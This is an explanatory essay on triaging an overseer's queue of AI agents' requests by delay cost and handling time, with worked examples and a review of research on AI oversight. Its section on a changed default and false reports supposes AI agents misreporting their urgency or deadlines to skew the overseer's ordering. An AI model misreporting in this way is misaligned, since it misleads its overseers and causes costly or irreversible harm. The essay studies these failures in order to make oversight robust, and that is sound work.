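Suppose five requests reach an overseer at the same moment, and each one costs the company money until she finishes dealing with it:

| Request | Cost of each minute's delay | Handling time |
|---|---|---|
| R1: delete a database (the software is holding the command) | $1 | 5 minutes |
| R2: correct a billing job that is still sending doubtful invoices | $20 | 4 minutes |
| R3: renew an expired credential that has blocked 200 agents | $20 in total | 2 minutes |
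| R4: settle a product question | $0.50 | 1 minute |
| R5: check a doubtful transfer that will execute in 30 minutes | nothing until then | 3 minutes |

If she ranks the requests by how much damage each action could do, the deletion goes first and the credential last. She then finishes R2 after 12 minutes, which costs $240, and R3 after 15 minutes, which costs $300. With $5 for R1 and $6.50 for R4, the total is $551.50.

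Smith's rule, which divides the cost of a minute's delay by the handling time, gives 10 for R3, 5 for R2, 0.5 for R4 and 0.2 for R1. R5 can go last because she will still finish it after 15 minutes, well before the transfer executes. This order costs $175.50, less than a third as much:

| Basis of the order | Order | Delay cost | R5 finished after |
|---|---|---|---|
| severity of the action | R1, R5, R2, R4, R3 | $551.50 | 8 minutes |
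| Smith's rule, with R5 last | R3, R2, R4, R1, R5 | $175.50 | 15 minutes |
| Smith's rule, with R5 third | R3, R2, R5, R4, R1 | $180.00 | 9 minutes |
| three levels, with the worst order inside each | R2, R3, R5, R1, R4 | $221.50 | 9 minutes |
| Smith's rule, without grouping R3 | R2, R4, R1, R3, R5 | $332.50 | 15 minutes |

The cheapest order isn't necessarily the best. She has to start R5 by minute 27, and in that order she plans to start it at minute 12. She will miss the deadline if overruns and new requests delay R5 by more than 15 minutes. Moving R5 to third place costs $4.50 and gives her another six spare minutes. If the transfer carries an expected loss of $5,000, the move pays for itself if it lowers the chance of missing the deadline by more than about one in 1,100.

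The three broad levels do nearly as well as exact scores. Even if she chooses the worst order inside each level, she keeps 88% of the saving over ranking by severity. The main gain comes from seeing that R2 and R3 are urgent and that R1 isn't, which doesn't take a precise estimate.

Grouping requests that share a cause matters more. If the software listed R3 as 200 separate requests, each would cost only 10 cents a minute and score 0.05, so all of them would rank below the product question and the held deletion. The delay cost would nearly double, even if her answer to the first of the 200 unblocked every agent.

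She can reduce the cost further with an interim order. Suppose she first spends half a minute pausing the billing job, which cuts the cost of late invoices to $1 a minute. She can then renew the credential, answer the product question, return to the billing job for its full four minutes, and then deal with R1 and R5. The total delay cost is $81.25. Reordering the original five requests can't bring it this low, because the saving comes from changing what happens while R2 waits.

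### A changed default and a false report

The order is reliable only if the records behind it are accurate. Suppose someone changes a setting so that the database deletion goes ahead after ten minutes without a reply, but the record still lists it as on hold. In the $175.50 order, the overseer opens R1 at minute 7 and finishes at minute 12, two minutes after the deletion has run. With R5 in third place, she doesn't open R1 until minute 10. Ranking by severity would have saved the database, because it puts R1 first whatever the default is.

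If the record showed the new default, the cheapest order that still saves the database would be R3, R1, R2, R4, R5. It would cost $273, which is $97.50 more than before. Restoring the old setting would avoid the increase.

False reports can do similar damage. If the billing agent describes its job as routine and reports a delay cost of 50 cents a minute instead of $20, R2 drops behind R4 and R1, more doubtful invoices go out, and the real cost rises from $175.50 to $289.50. If the product agent instead exaggerates its delay cost to $15 a minute, R4 goes first and the real cost is $212.50. The exaggeration does less harm here because R4 takes only a minute.

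A false deadline could be worse than either. If R5's agent reports 30 minutes when the bank will execute the transfer in 10, the cheapest order misses the real deadline by five minutes. The order that puts R5 third finishes it at minute 9, in time mostly by luck. Taking the deadline from the payment system instead of the agent would prevent the error.

### Evidence from real use

No published study appears to have tested a ranking like this one in a company's everyday work. Wang and colleagues give two signs that companies need one. OpenTable's customer-service agents follow escalation rules whose thresholds can change when too few staff are available, and employees at Anthropic have been building their own tools to triage agents' requests. Wang and colleagues report no results from either company, and their tests used simulations and a scripted manager. They also note that real people often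 answer several questions in one session, which their model doesn't allow.

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) extends the hospital comparison with three tiers of AI models that play nurses, physicians and specialists. Lower tiers pass difficult or risky cases upwards, and some cases go to a human clinician. The system beat the alternatives on four of five medical safety benchmarks. In a separate study with clinicians, expert feedback raised its accuracy in medical triage from 40% to 60%. These results concern the quality of the system's answers and don't show whether it puts a busy person's queue in a good order.

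They found that the AI models often asked for human review when they were highly confident, mostly in cases they rated as high or critical risk. A queue that ranked requests by the agent's uncertainty would have put many of those cases near the bottom.

Older fields have more experience, but their evidence is not much stronger. Alarms fell at the petrochemical plant the Energy Institute describes, but its account doesn't cover whether operators then missed fewer real problems. Zhao and colleagues still find major obstacles to using automated triage in practice, despite two decades of research on it. Long and colleagues' test of a dashboard for developers is still the experiment closest to the overseer's situation, but the dashboard did more than flag waiting agents.

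A company could test a new ranking without waiting for rare disasters by choosing at random each day between the new ranking and the old one, then comparing how much delays cost under each. If it used the delay costs in its own records, the new ranking would tend to look good even when those figures were wrong, because it uses the same figures to order the requests. The company could avoid this problem by counting outcomes directly, such as how many wrong invoices went out before someone answered the billing job's request.
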